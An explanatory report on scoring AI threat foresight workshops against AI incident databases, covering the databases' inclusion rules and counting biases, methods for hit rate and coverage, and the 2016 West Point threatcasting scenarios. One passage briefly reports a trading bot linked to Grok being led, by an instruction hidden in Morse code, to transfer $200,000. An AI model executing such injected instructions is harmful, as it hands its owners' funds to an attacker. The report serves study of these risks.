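# Did AI threat foresight workshops anticipate the incidents that followed?

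## What threat foresight workshops produce and what AI incident databases record

A threat foresight workshop is a structured meeting in which invited experts describe or rank possible future threats. Since about 2015, armies, universities and AI companies have held such workshops on how people might use AI systems to do harm and how the systems might go wrong by accident. Over much the same period, researchers and an intergovernmental body have built public databases of AI incidents, meaning real events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Some workshops described years that have now arrived, so readers can ask whether the experts foresaw what happened. The answer depends a good deal on what workshops write down and which events database editors accept.

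### Stories, rankings and games

In many exercises, participants write scenarios, which are descriptions of possible future events or crimes, usually without probabilities. The organisers brief a mixed group on technology and politics, then split it into small teams that each write a scenario. The best-known military version is threatcasting, a method of Arizona State University and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point. Teams write short stories about threats ten years ahead and work backwards to actions people could take now. They also name flags, which are observable events that would show that a threatening future is approaching. The two institutions held their first joint session in August 2016, so its horizon (the year or period by which its scenarios take place) is 2026.

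Other organisers ask participants to rank threats. In 2019 University College London brought together academics, police, officials and people from private companies to compare AI-enabled crimes on measures such as how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to stop. Ranking threats commits participants to more than telling a story does, because anyone can later check whether the order was right.

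Role-play games are the hardest to check. In Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge helped develop, players act as governments and AI companies and make decisions over several rounds, while facilitators work out the consequences. The events of a session depend on the choices of the people in the room, and its main product is what those people learn about each other's incentives.

Sponsors want different things from the workshops. An army wants to know what to train for and what to buy. A university centre for crime research wants to tell police where to focus, and an AI company wants to know how outsiders might abuse a model. But the workshops produce fairly similar outputs: stories or a ranked list, recommendations, and perhaps a set of warning signs. They rarely give probabilities, so most scenarios can't be graded the way weather forecasts are.

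Organisers usually object to grading scenarios against later events because the scenarios are meant to prepare people for a range of futures, not to predict one. Threatcasting teams describe futures to avoid as well as futures to aim for, and a threatening future may fail to arrive because somebody heeded the warning. This defence has some force for scenarios that did not come true, but it does not apply to harms that occurred and that no workshop had described. Sponsors also use the results to set priorities, and money spent defending against one threat is not available for another. If most of the following decade's harms fell outside the scenarios, the exercise steered its sponsors towards the wrong priorities, even if no participant claimed to be forecasting.

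### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The people who run each database decide for themselves what counts as one.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), one of the largest, began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and opened to the public in November 2020. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editors collect public claims and do not rule on whether they are true. The AI system need not be the only cause, but editors leave out an event if that particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. An event counts as a near harm only if something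 outside the system prevented the damage. For example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) puts risks that have not led to an event in a separate tier of "issues". McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed that tier in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* because reports that failed the incident test were accumulating in the review queue. Forecasts, laboratory demonstrations and model errors that nobody acted on normally stay out of the incident list. Even if security researchers have shown that an attack imagined in a workshop works, the AIID will ordinarily have no matching incident until someone uses it against a real target.

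Anyone can submit material to the AI Incident Database (AIID) through a web form, and human editors review it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most submitters had sent a single report while a handful had sent hundreds, and that the most active were current or former AIID editors. Each submission is a "report", typically a news article. An incident is the editors' own summary of an event, and many reports can share one incident ID number. In March 2025 Richards and colleagues counted 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, with between one and 58 reports per incident. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, the figure in the title of a talk by its head, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026).

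Incident 1558 is an example of how the AIID adds an entry. On 9 April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a US bankruptcy case, In re Prince Global Holdings Limited. Under the AIID's rules, someone who reads a news story about the filing submits the story's web address, headline, author, date and full text. An editor searches for the firm, the case and the court to see whether the event already has an incident number. If it does, the story becomes another report under that number; if not, the editor applies the inclusion test. Errors in a private draft would have failed the test, but these reached a court, where they could burden the judge and the parties, which the guide treats as harm.

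The editor then writes a title and a paragraph of about 500 characters, and dates the record to the day of the filing, even if the press reported it much later. Under the guide, the editor pairs the firm's name with a reusable class, "law firms", so that researchers can find similar cases. Editors are also told not to use a law firm's client list to guess who built an undisclosed tool. They add a later apology or court sanction to the same record instead of creating a new incident. The title of the finished entry, as listed in Atherton (2026) in *AI Incident Roundup*, keeps the word "reportedly".

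Repeated events are hard to count under this system. Editors may log a repeat as a "variant" when the same system does similar harm for similar reasons, and they may treat a coordinated campaign as one incident while giving a notable episode within it its own number. As a result, incidents that each add one to the total can differ greatly in scale. Incident 1482 is a single $13,000 extortion in which a synthetic voice reportedly imitated a man's daughter, while Incident 1589 is a software platform reportedly used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds.

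The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository works much like the AIID, drawing on news and trade media and putting public submissions through editorial review. Its definition of an incident is narrower in one respect. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as a "sudden" event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Both collections count by event, so several articles about one event should lead to one entry.

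The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software for work that editors do at other databases. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents, where an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, from hazards, where it plausibly could have. The harms include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss that the AIID would record as an incident therefore counts as a hazard in the OECD monitor.

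The OECD's monitor gets its events from a commercial news service, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those that mention AI. The public cannot yet submit incidents, but the OECD is developing a process for that. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the majority label. To merge duplicates, the software compares each new summary with the ten most similar existing ones, and a model judges whether they describe the same event. The software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a long-running story can inflate the count.

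The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* puts the tracker's coverage at 1,600 incidents. Because its reports come from the AIID, the tracker is not a fourth independent collection, and finding an event in both adds no confirmation. The severity ratings are also less reliable than they look. In a pilot check on ten incidents, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that two expert reviewers, working separately, reached only "fair" agreement on how serious the harms were, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several models agreed more closely than that with the reviewers' eventual consensus, but that consensus is a weak standard because the reviewers' initial ratings differed so much.

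### Misuse and failure

All of these collections mix misuse and failure, which a comparison with workshops has to keep apart. Misuse is harm that someone intends and uses AI to cause. The tool may work exactly as designed, as when a scammer uses a convincing deepfake. Failure is harm that nobody intended, as when a court filing cites authorities that an AI system invented. The guide to the AIID adds security incidents, in which an attacker exploits an AI system, and allows the categories to overlap. In May 2026, for example, a user of the social network X reportedly got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens by hiding an instruction in Morse code. This was misuse because the user meant to take the money, but it also depended on the bot executing an instruction it should have rejected.

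Participants in threat workshops tend to start by asking what an adversary might do, while database editors start from a harm and ask whether AI had a part in it, even when there is no adversary.

### Totals and reporting bias

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 362 AIID incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's automated monitor records far more. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AIID's total for all of 2025. The monitor's public listing (OECD, 2025) held about 17,000 incidents and hazards by mid-September 2026. One of the newest entries was a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand in simulated environments. The AIID's rules would normally class this as an issue at most.

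None of these totals measures how much harm AI does, because databases don't record every harm that occurs. This reporting bias is greater for some kinds of harm than for others.

Most of the skew in the AI Incident Database (AIID) comes from its reliance on news. Stanford HAI notes that the AIID leans towards English-language media and high-visibility cases. According to the database's own history, the compilers of early entries worked through the first three pages of Google results. What journalists find interesting still shapes the record. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AIID (2026) linked the number of deepfake scams among its new entries to their prominence in reporting.

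The number of incidents recorded also depends on where editors look. Between May and July 2026 the AIID gained 148 entries, at least 15 of them about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted him to search back through the local press. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, which police allegedly based on a facial recognition lead and which was added about five years later. Late additions like this keep raising the counts for past years, and the most recent years are probably the least complete.

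Military harms are even harder to see. Every entry needs a public source, so a failure inside a classified programme can enter only if it leaks or happens in public. The batch does include a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system reportedly played a part, and a US Navy unmanned vessel that capsized a support boat in 2025. Public reports about security forces can also be held back because they don't meet the inclusion test. McGregor and colleagues described at least nine reports of Israeli facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints that the AIID had held back because there was no known case of the system misidentifying someone. The checkpoint operators are presumably best placed to document such a case.

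Incident databases also miss slow and diffuse harms, because these have no date. Li and colleagues note that a database of single events is unlikely to capture damage that builds up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking or a contribution to global warming. The AIID's rules classify a study that finds a statistical pattern of discrimination but no identifiable case as an issue rather than an incident. Atherton and McGregor add that harms inside private organisations, or in the routine work of an administration, may be under-represented.

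The steep growth in the totals needs the same caution. Some of it surely reflects more harm, because far more people now use AI. Some reflects more journalists writing about AI. The OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention. The count can also rise while the technology gets safer. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which are becoming safer per mile while companies put many more of them on the road.

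These gaps affect some workshop scenarios more than others. A search that finds no matching incidents is weak evidence against a scenario about military targeting or the slow erosion of public trust, but stronger evidence against one about consumer fraud, which victims report and newspapers readily cover.

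## How a workshop's scenarios can be scored against recorded incidents

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores threat workshops against an incident database. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) comes closest. It compares the risks that AI developers report with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 incidents in the AIID, but it does not cover workshops. The matches between scenarios and incidents in the following sections are therefore judgements, and a second scorer applying the same rule would probably change a few.

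### What counts as a match

In one hypothetical scenario, a criminal gang clones a chief executive's voice, phones the company's finance office and talks a clerk into sending money abroad. A real incident can resemble this scenario to different degrees.

In a theme match, the scenario and the incident share only a broad subject. The theft through the Grok-linked trading bot would be a theme match for a scenario about theft by cloned voice, because both are thefts that use AI. But the thief impersonated nobody, so preparing for cloned voices would not have made a company any safer from this theft.

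A mechanism match requires the same kind of harm and the same way of using AI to produce it. The $13,000 voice extortion would qualify, because the criminals reportedly got money by imitating someone the victim knew. A full match also requires the same kind of actor, the same target and the same consequence. For the invented scenario, those would be an organised gang, a company's finance staff and a transfer abroad.

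The mechanism match is the most useful of these tests. Almost any list of AI crimes will produce theme matches. A full match is too strict a test because the details of the scenarios are partly accidental. *Threatcasting* (Vanatta and Johnson, 2018), for example, describes small groups rolling a 20-sided die to choose which expert ideas go into their scenario. Defenders can also prepare for a mechanism without knowing who will use it. A rule that staff must call back before sending money, for instance, helps against cloned voices.

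### Hit rate, coverage and precedents

The hit rate is the share of an exercise's scenarios that an incident later matched:

hit rate = matched scenarios ÷ scenarios whose horizon has closed

The scorer leaves scenarios whose time horizon has not yet ended out of both numbers. Otherwise, the scorer could count the scenarios that had already come true and treat all the others as pending rather than as misses. An incident counts only if it happened after the workshop and before the scenario's time horizon ended.

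Coverage starts from the other side, with what happened:

coverage = kinds of incident the exercise described ÷ kinds of incident recorded

The coverage score counts kinds of incident rather than individual database entries, because entries differ so much in scale. The scorer decides how finely to divide the kinds, and a finer division usually lowers the score. Coverage scores are therefore comparable only between exercises scored against the same list of kinds.

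An exercise can do well on coverage and badly on hit rate. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) used statistics from diagnostic testing to grade the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which gives early warning of new health technologies. They compared its predictions with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later. The centre had picked out 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter (its coverage), but only 14% of the technologies it picked out mattered (its hit rate). The sample was small, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 36% to 92% for coverage and from 6% to 30% for the hit rate. A health service might well accept many false alarms if each one takes little work to check.

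Some matches show little foresight because the scenario had a precedent, meaning a documented case of the same kind from before the workshop. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) gives examples from a 1964 study by the research institute RAND. One forecast was that the military would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but the bazooka had appeared by 1942. Another expected vaccines against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, although doctors had been using such vaccines since the early 1900s. The analysts who checked these forecasts suspected that they were misreading them.

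A match with a precedent still has some value to a sponsor, because participants may have correctly judged that a rare trick would become common. But they may equally have repeated a story from that month's newspapers, so these matches should be counted separately.

The choice of test can change the score a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. A workshop writes 20 scenarios, and the horizon has passed for all of them. Twelve have at least a theme match, so the hit rate is 60%. Five of the twelve are also mechanism matches, and counting only those gives 25%. Two of those five had precedents, and excluding them lowers the rate to 15%. The organisers could cite 60% and a critic 15%, and both figures would be correct. If the databases hold 25 kinds of incident from the same years, and the five mechanism matches fall into four of them, coverage is 16%.

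### Longer lists, vaguer lists and a fair baseline

The effect of a list's length is easiest to see in a much older set of forecasts. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley published the results of his twice-daily forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in 18 regions of the United States. As Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, recounts, Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. The observers recorded 51 tornadoes, so his hit rate was 28% and his coverage 55%. (Meteorologists use "hit rate" for what is here called coverage, which can confuse anyone reading across the two fields.)

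Stephenson then works out what would have happened if Finley had dropped about half of his tornado forecasts by coin toss. He would have caught 14 of the 51 tornadoes with 51 forecasts. Coverage would have halved to 27%, while the hit rate would have hardly changed. Conversely, a workshop can raise its coverage without any gain in judgement by doubling its list with scenarios of similar quality.

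Vague wording raises both measures. A scenario such as "Criminals will use AI to deceive people" would match a large part of any incident database. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a grant-maker's review of old forecasting exercises, cites a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Scorers can correct for this by giving credit only for what participants wrote down. If a scenario names no mechanism, it can earn a theme match at most.

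Specific scenarios also seem more useful to the people who commission them. The Applied Ecologist's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) describes an annual scan for new threats to wildlife. In the organisers' experience, the most successful topics were often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Vague topics tended to be familiar already and hard to respond to.

Even a hit rate for specific scenarios means little until someone compares it with what an uninformed person would have scored. Finley claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct, counting the times he had rightly forecast no tornado. A critic, Gilbert, pointed out that same year that Finley would have reached 98.2% by never forecasting a tornado. Finley did have some skill, however. Stephenson calculates that random forecasts with the same number of tornado warnings would have caught about two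 of the 51 tornadoes.

Nobody can do that calculation for a threat workshop, because participants don't list the threats they expect not to happen. Open Philanthropy suggests polling broadly educated people at the time of the exercise. Where no such poll exists, the fairest substitute is the list that an attentive reader of that year's news would have written. It should contain as many scenarios as the workshop's list, draw only on articles from before the workshop, and be scored by the same rule. In the invented example, if the news reader's 20 scenarios had included four mechanism matches, the baseline would be 20% against the workshop's 25%, a difference of one scenario.

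A baseline reconstructed years later is prone to hindsight bias because the person compiling it knows which stories turned out to matter. Choosing the news outlets and search terms before looking at the incidents reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

### How researchers graded earlier forecasts

Researchers have graded technology forecasts this way, and their scores depend heavily on what they counted as a success. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Their five sources included a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. They discarded statements too vague to assess and removed the caveats from the rest, so that "X may be available if the research goes well" became "X will be available". This left 81 forecasts.

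Ten senior US Army scientists independently graded the forecasts in the fields they knew, producing 637 assessments. A forecast counted as entirely true if somebody in any technologically developed country had tested and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or put one into operation, even experimentally. The scientists could also give partial credit. They often agreed, but not always. For the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six scientists called it entirely true, one gave it 0.7 and one gave it zero. Kott and Perconti settled such disagreements by weighing expertise and published evidence instead of taking the average.

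The mean score was 0.76 out of 1. Counting a score of at least 0.5 as correct, 81% of the forecasts were correct. On the looser test of whether a forecast had pointed towards a line of research that was still active and promising, 89% passed. Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection.

That difference offers only limited encouragement about AI forecasts, because the Army scientists were judging whether a technology would exist, which is easier to foresee than whether somebody will do a particular kind of harm with it. They also graded forecasts for 2020 two years early. The study has no coverage figure, because Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that arrived without anyone in their sample having forecast them. They acknowledge this gap and call missing such a technology "just as serious"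 as a wrong forecast.

Mullins used a stricter test on a broader collection. Working for Open Philanthropy, Mullins's team at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology extracted 761 assessable forecasts of at least ten years from 16 documents on technology, the economy, population, energy, natural resources and the environment. The team could establish what had happened for only 435 of them, or 57%. A forecast succeeded if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of the 435 succeeded.

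With 12 outliers removed, forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49% of the time, those from scenarios and games 31%, and those from expert opinion 17%. Mullins concluded that every method beat a random guess, estimated at 21%. That is hard to accept, because expert opinion scored below the guess and the statistical test could show only whether a method did worse than guessing. Failing to show that a method did worse is not evidence that it did better. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, though, so the 17% mostly reflects that one exercise.

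The random guess is a poor baseline. It assumes an event is equally likely in any year of a 59-year span, so it accounts for luck with dates but not for how obvious the event was. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the work, did not find it convincing either.

The timing rule probably explains much of the difference between these results and the Army study's. Kott and Perconti contrast their 0.76 with the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found earlier for forecasts of 11 years or more. Fye's study also required events to fall inside a 30% window, while the Army scientists accepted anything that existed by the deadline. Workshop scenarios usually describe a threat that could arise by some year, so a deadline suits them better than a window.

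A hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how confident the forecasters were. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations for the years before 2000 and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of them. About 45% came true, according to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That rate would be impressive for a list of long shots, but given Kahn and Wiener's stated confidence, it was a sign of severe overconfidence. Most threat workshops leave no statement of confidence to compare with the outcome.

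Among these graded exercises, the one most like a threat workshop is an expert scan from conservation. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) used scientific papers and news reports to trace the 15 little-known issues that the group's first scan had identified in 2009. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had a small effect, and three had not emerged. The scan scores 33% if only widespread effects count, and 73% if moderate ones do too. The reviewers were grading their own scan, which gave them a reason to be generous.

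Another self-review covers four cybersecurity scenarios for 2025, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organisation CNA developed in 2018. In one, quantum computing spread to criminal networks despite attempts to contain it. In another, companies handed their security to an AI system that found intrusions and patched weaknesses in real time. In *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, published in May 2025, Merrill and Weber (2025) sorted the results into what the scenarios got right, trends they underestimated, what they missed and what nobody could have foreseen.

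In their review, Merrill and Weber give no score, hit rate or baseline. The successes they list are broad: technologies such as AI advanced in sudden jumps, and governments came to treat chips and AI as national assets. Under the rule above, these would be theme matches at best. They don't go through the four imagined worlds and say which central events happened.

Merrill and Weber call their own scenarios' failure to anticipate ransomware an "unacceptable miss". Ransomware grew because criminals found a better business model, not because of a technical advance, and they blame the miss on a focus on technology at the expense of economic incentives. They class attacks through software suppliers with the pandemic, as something they could not have foreseen. A coverage figure would count both ransomware and supplier attacks as misses, regardless of whether they could have been foreseen.

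### Objections to keeping score

Some practitioners recommend a form of scoring themselves, which weakens the objection that scenarios are not predictions. Vanatta and Johnson write that threatcasting is not a crystal ball, yet they propose checking whether the nearest flag appeared on time. They also suggest software that would search the internet for flags to test how accurate the imagined futures were. Accuracy may not be the only benefit. Kott and Perconti cite an argument by the forecasting researchers Rowe and Wright that the agreement people reach while making a forecast may be worth more than the forecast. A low hit rate neither proves nor disproves that benefit, which needs its own evidence.

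A warning may prevent the event it predicts if people act on it, and this is harder to account for. Simpson and colleagues raise this problem about their own results, noting that an early warning system is partly meant to control the spread of new technologies and so can score lower when it succeeds.

A scorer can often check a claim that a workshop's warning prevented an incident. Threatcasting teams name "gates", which are actions that defenders could take to stop or soften the threat, and Vanatta and Johnson suggest asking afterwards whether those actions worked. The scorer needs evidence that somebody took the action because of the warning, and can also look at places where nobody acted. If a bank in one country blocks a fraud that the workshop described, the criminals will probably try it elsewhere, and even failed attempts may leave traces. A scenario with good evidence of prevention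 belongs in a separate count, outside the hit rate. Without such evidence it stays unmatched, because otherwise the organisers could claim every threat that never arrived as a success.

Scenarios about rare catastrophes are hard to score because even accurately judged risks may not materialise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten scenarios each describe a different, independent disaster with a 5% chance of happening before its horizon. Even if the participants judged every chance perfectly, the probability that none of the disasters occurs is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so an empty record would reveal very little about their judgement. Stephenson adds that failing to forecast a tornado generally does more damage than a false alarm, so a sponsor may reasonably pay for warnings even if most of the predicted events never happen.

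For these reasons, a scorer should list catastrophes separately from ordinary crimes and accidents when reporting the hit rate. Catastrophe scenarios should still be held to their dates. If participants placed a disaster in 2026 and it has not happened by the end of that year, the scenario is unmatched, and anyone who still expects the disaster can name a new date. The possibility of a future catastrophe also does not excuse a workshop for missing the common harms recorded in the databases.

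Reporting bias affects the two measures differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI harms are so under-reported that database counts are probably a reasonable lower bound for most kinds. Better records could therefore add matches to the hit rate but would rarely remove any, so the figure is closer to a minimum. Coverage could rise or fall, because a newly discovered kind of harm always adds to the number of recorded kinds but adds to the number foreseen only if the workshop had described it.

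A scorer can reduce the problem by searching court records, official inquiries and news archives before marking a scenario as unmatched. Kott and Perconti found that relying on open sources was only a minor handicap, even for military technology. But they were looking for equipment that manufacturers demonstrate and sell, not for errors that an army or a company would rather not disclose.

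## 2016 onwards: US Army threat scenarios for 2026 and 2027, and later military exercises

In August 2016, twenty-five people met for two days at West Point to imagine the cyber threats of 2026. Thirteen of them worked for the Army Cyber Institute. The others included a New York police officer, employees of Citigroup and the insurer USAA, and Chris Claremont, a writer of the *X-Men* comics. Johnson's *A Widening Attack Plain* reproduces the teams' worksheets alongside the conclusions, so readers can follow the threatcasting process from the first briefing to the final list of flags.

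### From expert briefings to flags

The participants began with seven briefings. A psychologist explained how people detect danger, and other speakers covered intelligent tools, trends in land warfare, the state of security, global supply chains and terrorists' use of technology. The seventh summarised five cybersecurity scenarios for 2020 from the Berkeley centre whose later scenarios Merrill and Weber reviewed. The Berkeley and West Point exercises are therefore not independent warnings where they agree.

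After discussing the briefings, the participants split into seven teams. Each team rolled dice to pick one point from every briefing and built a future around the seven results. The team invented a person with a home, a job and a family, and decided how a threat would reach that person. They answered questions from the victim's perspective, such as what the person would notice first, and then from the attacker's, such as which partners they would need.

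The teams then worked backwards to the present, a step called backcasting. They listed gates that defenders could act on and flags that were beyond defenders' control, and set targets for four and eight years ahead. On the second day the teams rolled again, which brought the total to 14 futures. Most were set in 2026, but one team chose 2050 for an attack on automated German factories and another chose the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. Those two dates have not yet passed.

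In a closing exercise, participants sorted the material into two threats and two areas for action. In the threat they called "War on Reality", attackers feed false data to automated systems. In "Efficiency is Easy to Hack", attackers exploit whatever an automated system is built to maximise.

The dice are meant to stop people from choosing points that fit the future they already expect, but they also make the results harder to interpret. Vanatta and Johnson record that the six talks at the next workshop, in May 2017, yielded 19, 15, 10, 15, 11 and 20 points. That allows about 9.4 million combinations, and the teams wrote 22 futures. What a team describes depends partly on what it rolled, so a later match with real events is weaker evidence that its members judged the future well.

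The dice still left the teams a lot of freedom. One West Point team rolled "micro-targeting" and "international norms" but wrote a story about refrigerators in which neither matters much.

### The refrigerator attack

In the story, set in 2025, Mike supervises a distribution centre near the port of Red Hook in Brooklyn, where an AI system runs the logistics and leaves him little to do. One autumn day, orders for milk surge as if all of New York had run out. The system sends its self-driving trucks to fetch more and delays less profitable deliveries, such as repair parts.

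Terrorists sponsored by Kraznovia, a fictional country, have caused the surge. They have spent years studying the port's radiation scanners, which tend to fail when the temperature is near freezing, and have paid a port worker to tell them about the next breakdown. Through a small company in New Jersey, they can see everything moving in the region's supply chain. They have also hired a criminal service that controls millions of smart refrigerators.

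When two of the port's three scanners fail, the terrorists locate the spare detectors in a Pennsylvania warehouse. They instruct the refrigerators to order dairy products at express rates, and the logistics system delays the detectors to make room. The port resorts to inspecting a fraction of its containers by hand, which gives the terrorists a 90% chance of getting a dirty bomb through. The bomb explodes before it reaches the city centre, but it kills many people near the port, including Mike.

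The team's worksheet differs from this published version. Its main character is Michael Hammer, a UPS warehouse manager, and the refrigerators order baby milk. The main danger is that Hammer cannot override the automated system. The team's first remedy was to keep enough people on hand to take over. The team cited a computer failure at Delta Air Lines that month as an example of what happens without them.

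No known incident matches the central mechanism, in which attackers use false orders to trick an automated logistics system into causing a delay. Some parts of the plot did occur soon afterwards. In October 2016 criminals used Mirai, a network of hacked cameras, routers and other household devices, to knock major websites offline. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware stopped work at terminals of the shipping company Maersk, including one in Elizabeth, New Jersey, in the same port complex as Red Hook. Both are theme matches at most, and neither attack depended on AI.

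Both pieces also had precedents. In January 2014 the security company Proofpoint reported that a refrigerator was among the household devices sending out spam. The thieves who stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013 got in through a heating and ventilation contractor, a case the workshop's supply chain expert described.

The closest real parallel to the logistics failure came in March 2020 and involved no attacker. When the pandemic caused a rush for household staples, Amazon temporarily stopped accepting many other goods at its warehouses. Its managers announced the decision, whereas the danger in the story is that nobody notices what the system has pushed aside.

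Recorded accidents in automated warehouses have been much more local. At an Amazon site in New Jersey in December 2018, a machine reportedly punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. In July 2021, three robots collided at a warehouse of the British grocer Ocado and started a fire that forced the company to cancel thousands of orders.

The workshop probably did not prevent the refrigerator attack. Participants called for minimum security standards for connected devices, and in December 2020 such standards became law for devices that the federal government buys. But senators had first proposed that law in 2017, after the Mirai attacks had made the problem widely known.

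### Which flags had appeared by December 2026

Johnson combined the teams' suggestions into 24 flags. The table covers the 11 that are specific enough to check and most relevant to machines, cyberattacks or politics. Most of the others, such as an "expansion of identity definition", are too vague. The last column gives precedents from before the workshop.

| Flag | Position in early December 2026 | Result | Precedent |
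|---|---|---|---|
| An election hack makes people question the result's legitimacy | Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails in 2016 | Met before publication | The hack was public by June 2016 |
| Machines kill autonomously in war and in policing | Disputed reports from Libya in 2020; no known police case | Not established | Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft in 2003 after misidentifying them |
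| A hacked automated vehicle causes a death or large compensation | No known case | Unmet | Researchers took control of a moving Jeep in 2015 |
| Hackers attack Amazon's supply chain | No known case of disrupted logistics | Unmet | The Target breach of 2013 |
| A hack does substantial financial damage to a major company | NotPetya cost Maersk up to $300 million in 2017 | Met | The Target breach |
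| The US answers a cyberattack with physical force and admits it | No clear case | Unmet | A US strike killed an Islamic State hacker in 2015 |
| The US leaves NATO | No formal withdrawal | Unmet | None |
| The US cancels its NAFTA and TPP trade agreements | It left the TPP in 2017 and replaced NAFTA in 2020 | Partly met | None, but Donald Trump had promised it |
| The EU's privacy laws disappear | A stricter law took effect in 2018 | Unmet | None |
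| The US reverses net neutrality | Regulators repealed the rules in December 2017 | Met | A court struck down earlier rules in 2014 |
| Global recession | The world economy shrank in 2020 | Met | The recession of 2009 |

Four of the 11 flags were clearly met. All four had precedents, and none needed AI. The flags that depended on automated machines are unmet or in dispute, although the workshop's main conclusions were about automation.

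The election flag shows that a match between a flag and real events can be weak evidence of foresight. Johnson supports it with a news report of 30 December 2016 on Russian hacking, so the flag had already appeared by the time readers first saw it. The participants also had recent news to draw on. The theft of the Democratic National Committee's files became public in June 2016, and WikiLeaks published thousands of its emails in July, weeks before the workshop. One group wrote only "November 8th, 2016", the date of the presidential election, without describing an event.

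Other flags came from that summer's news. *Pokémon Go*, a mobile game that sends players around their neighbourhoods, came out in July 2016, and by August the list of flags included its hacking. British voters had chosen to leave the EU in June, which may explain why participants linked the end of European privacy law to a collapse of the EU. But the EU had adopted a new privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, four months before the workshop.

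According to Johnson, there is usually no going back once a flag has occurred. The repeal of net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, was an exception. Regulators repealed the rule in 2017 and restored it in 2024, and a court struck it down in January 2025. An analyst who had marked this flag as permanent in 2017 would have been wrong for part of 2024.

The participants were right that automated vehicles would kill people and lead to large payouts, but wrong about the cause. Two fatal crashes resulted from failures that stronger protection against hackers would not have prevented. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, the city that had hosted the second threatcasting workshop ten months earlier. Investigators found that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of her and that the safety operator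 had been looking at a phone. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash that involved its Autopilot system.

A related flag was that society would move responsibility from the driver to the machine. This has only partly happened. Arizona prosecutors charged the Uber car's operator but not the company, and the Florida jury put two-thirds of the blame on the Tesla's driver. Britain went further in 2024 with a law that protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how an approved car drives itself.

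Amazon's own logistics have apparently not suffered a disruptive hack. The nearest case came in June 2025, when a cyberattack on United Natural Foods, the main distributor for Amazon's grocery chain Whole Foods, left some shelves empty. Because the attack hit a supplier, it fits the warnings of the workshop's supply chain expert better than it fits the flag.

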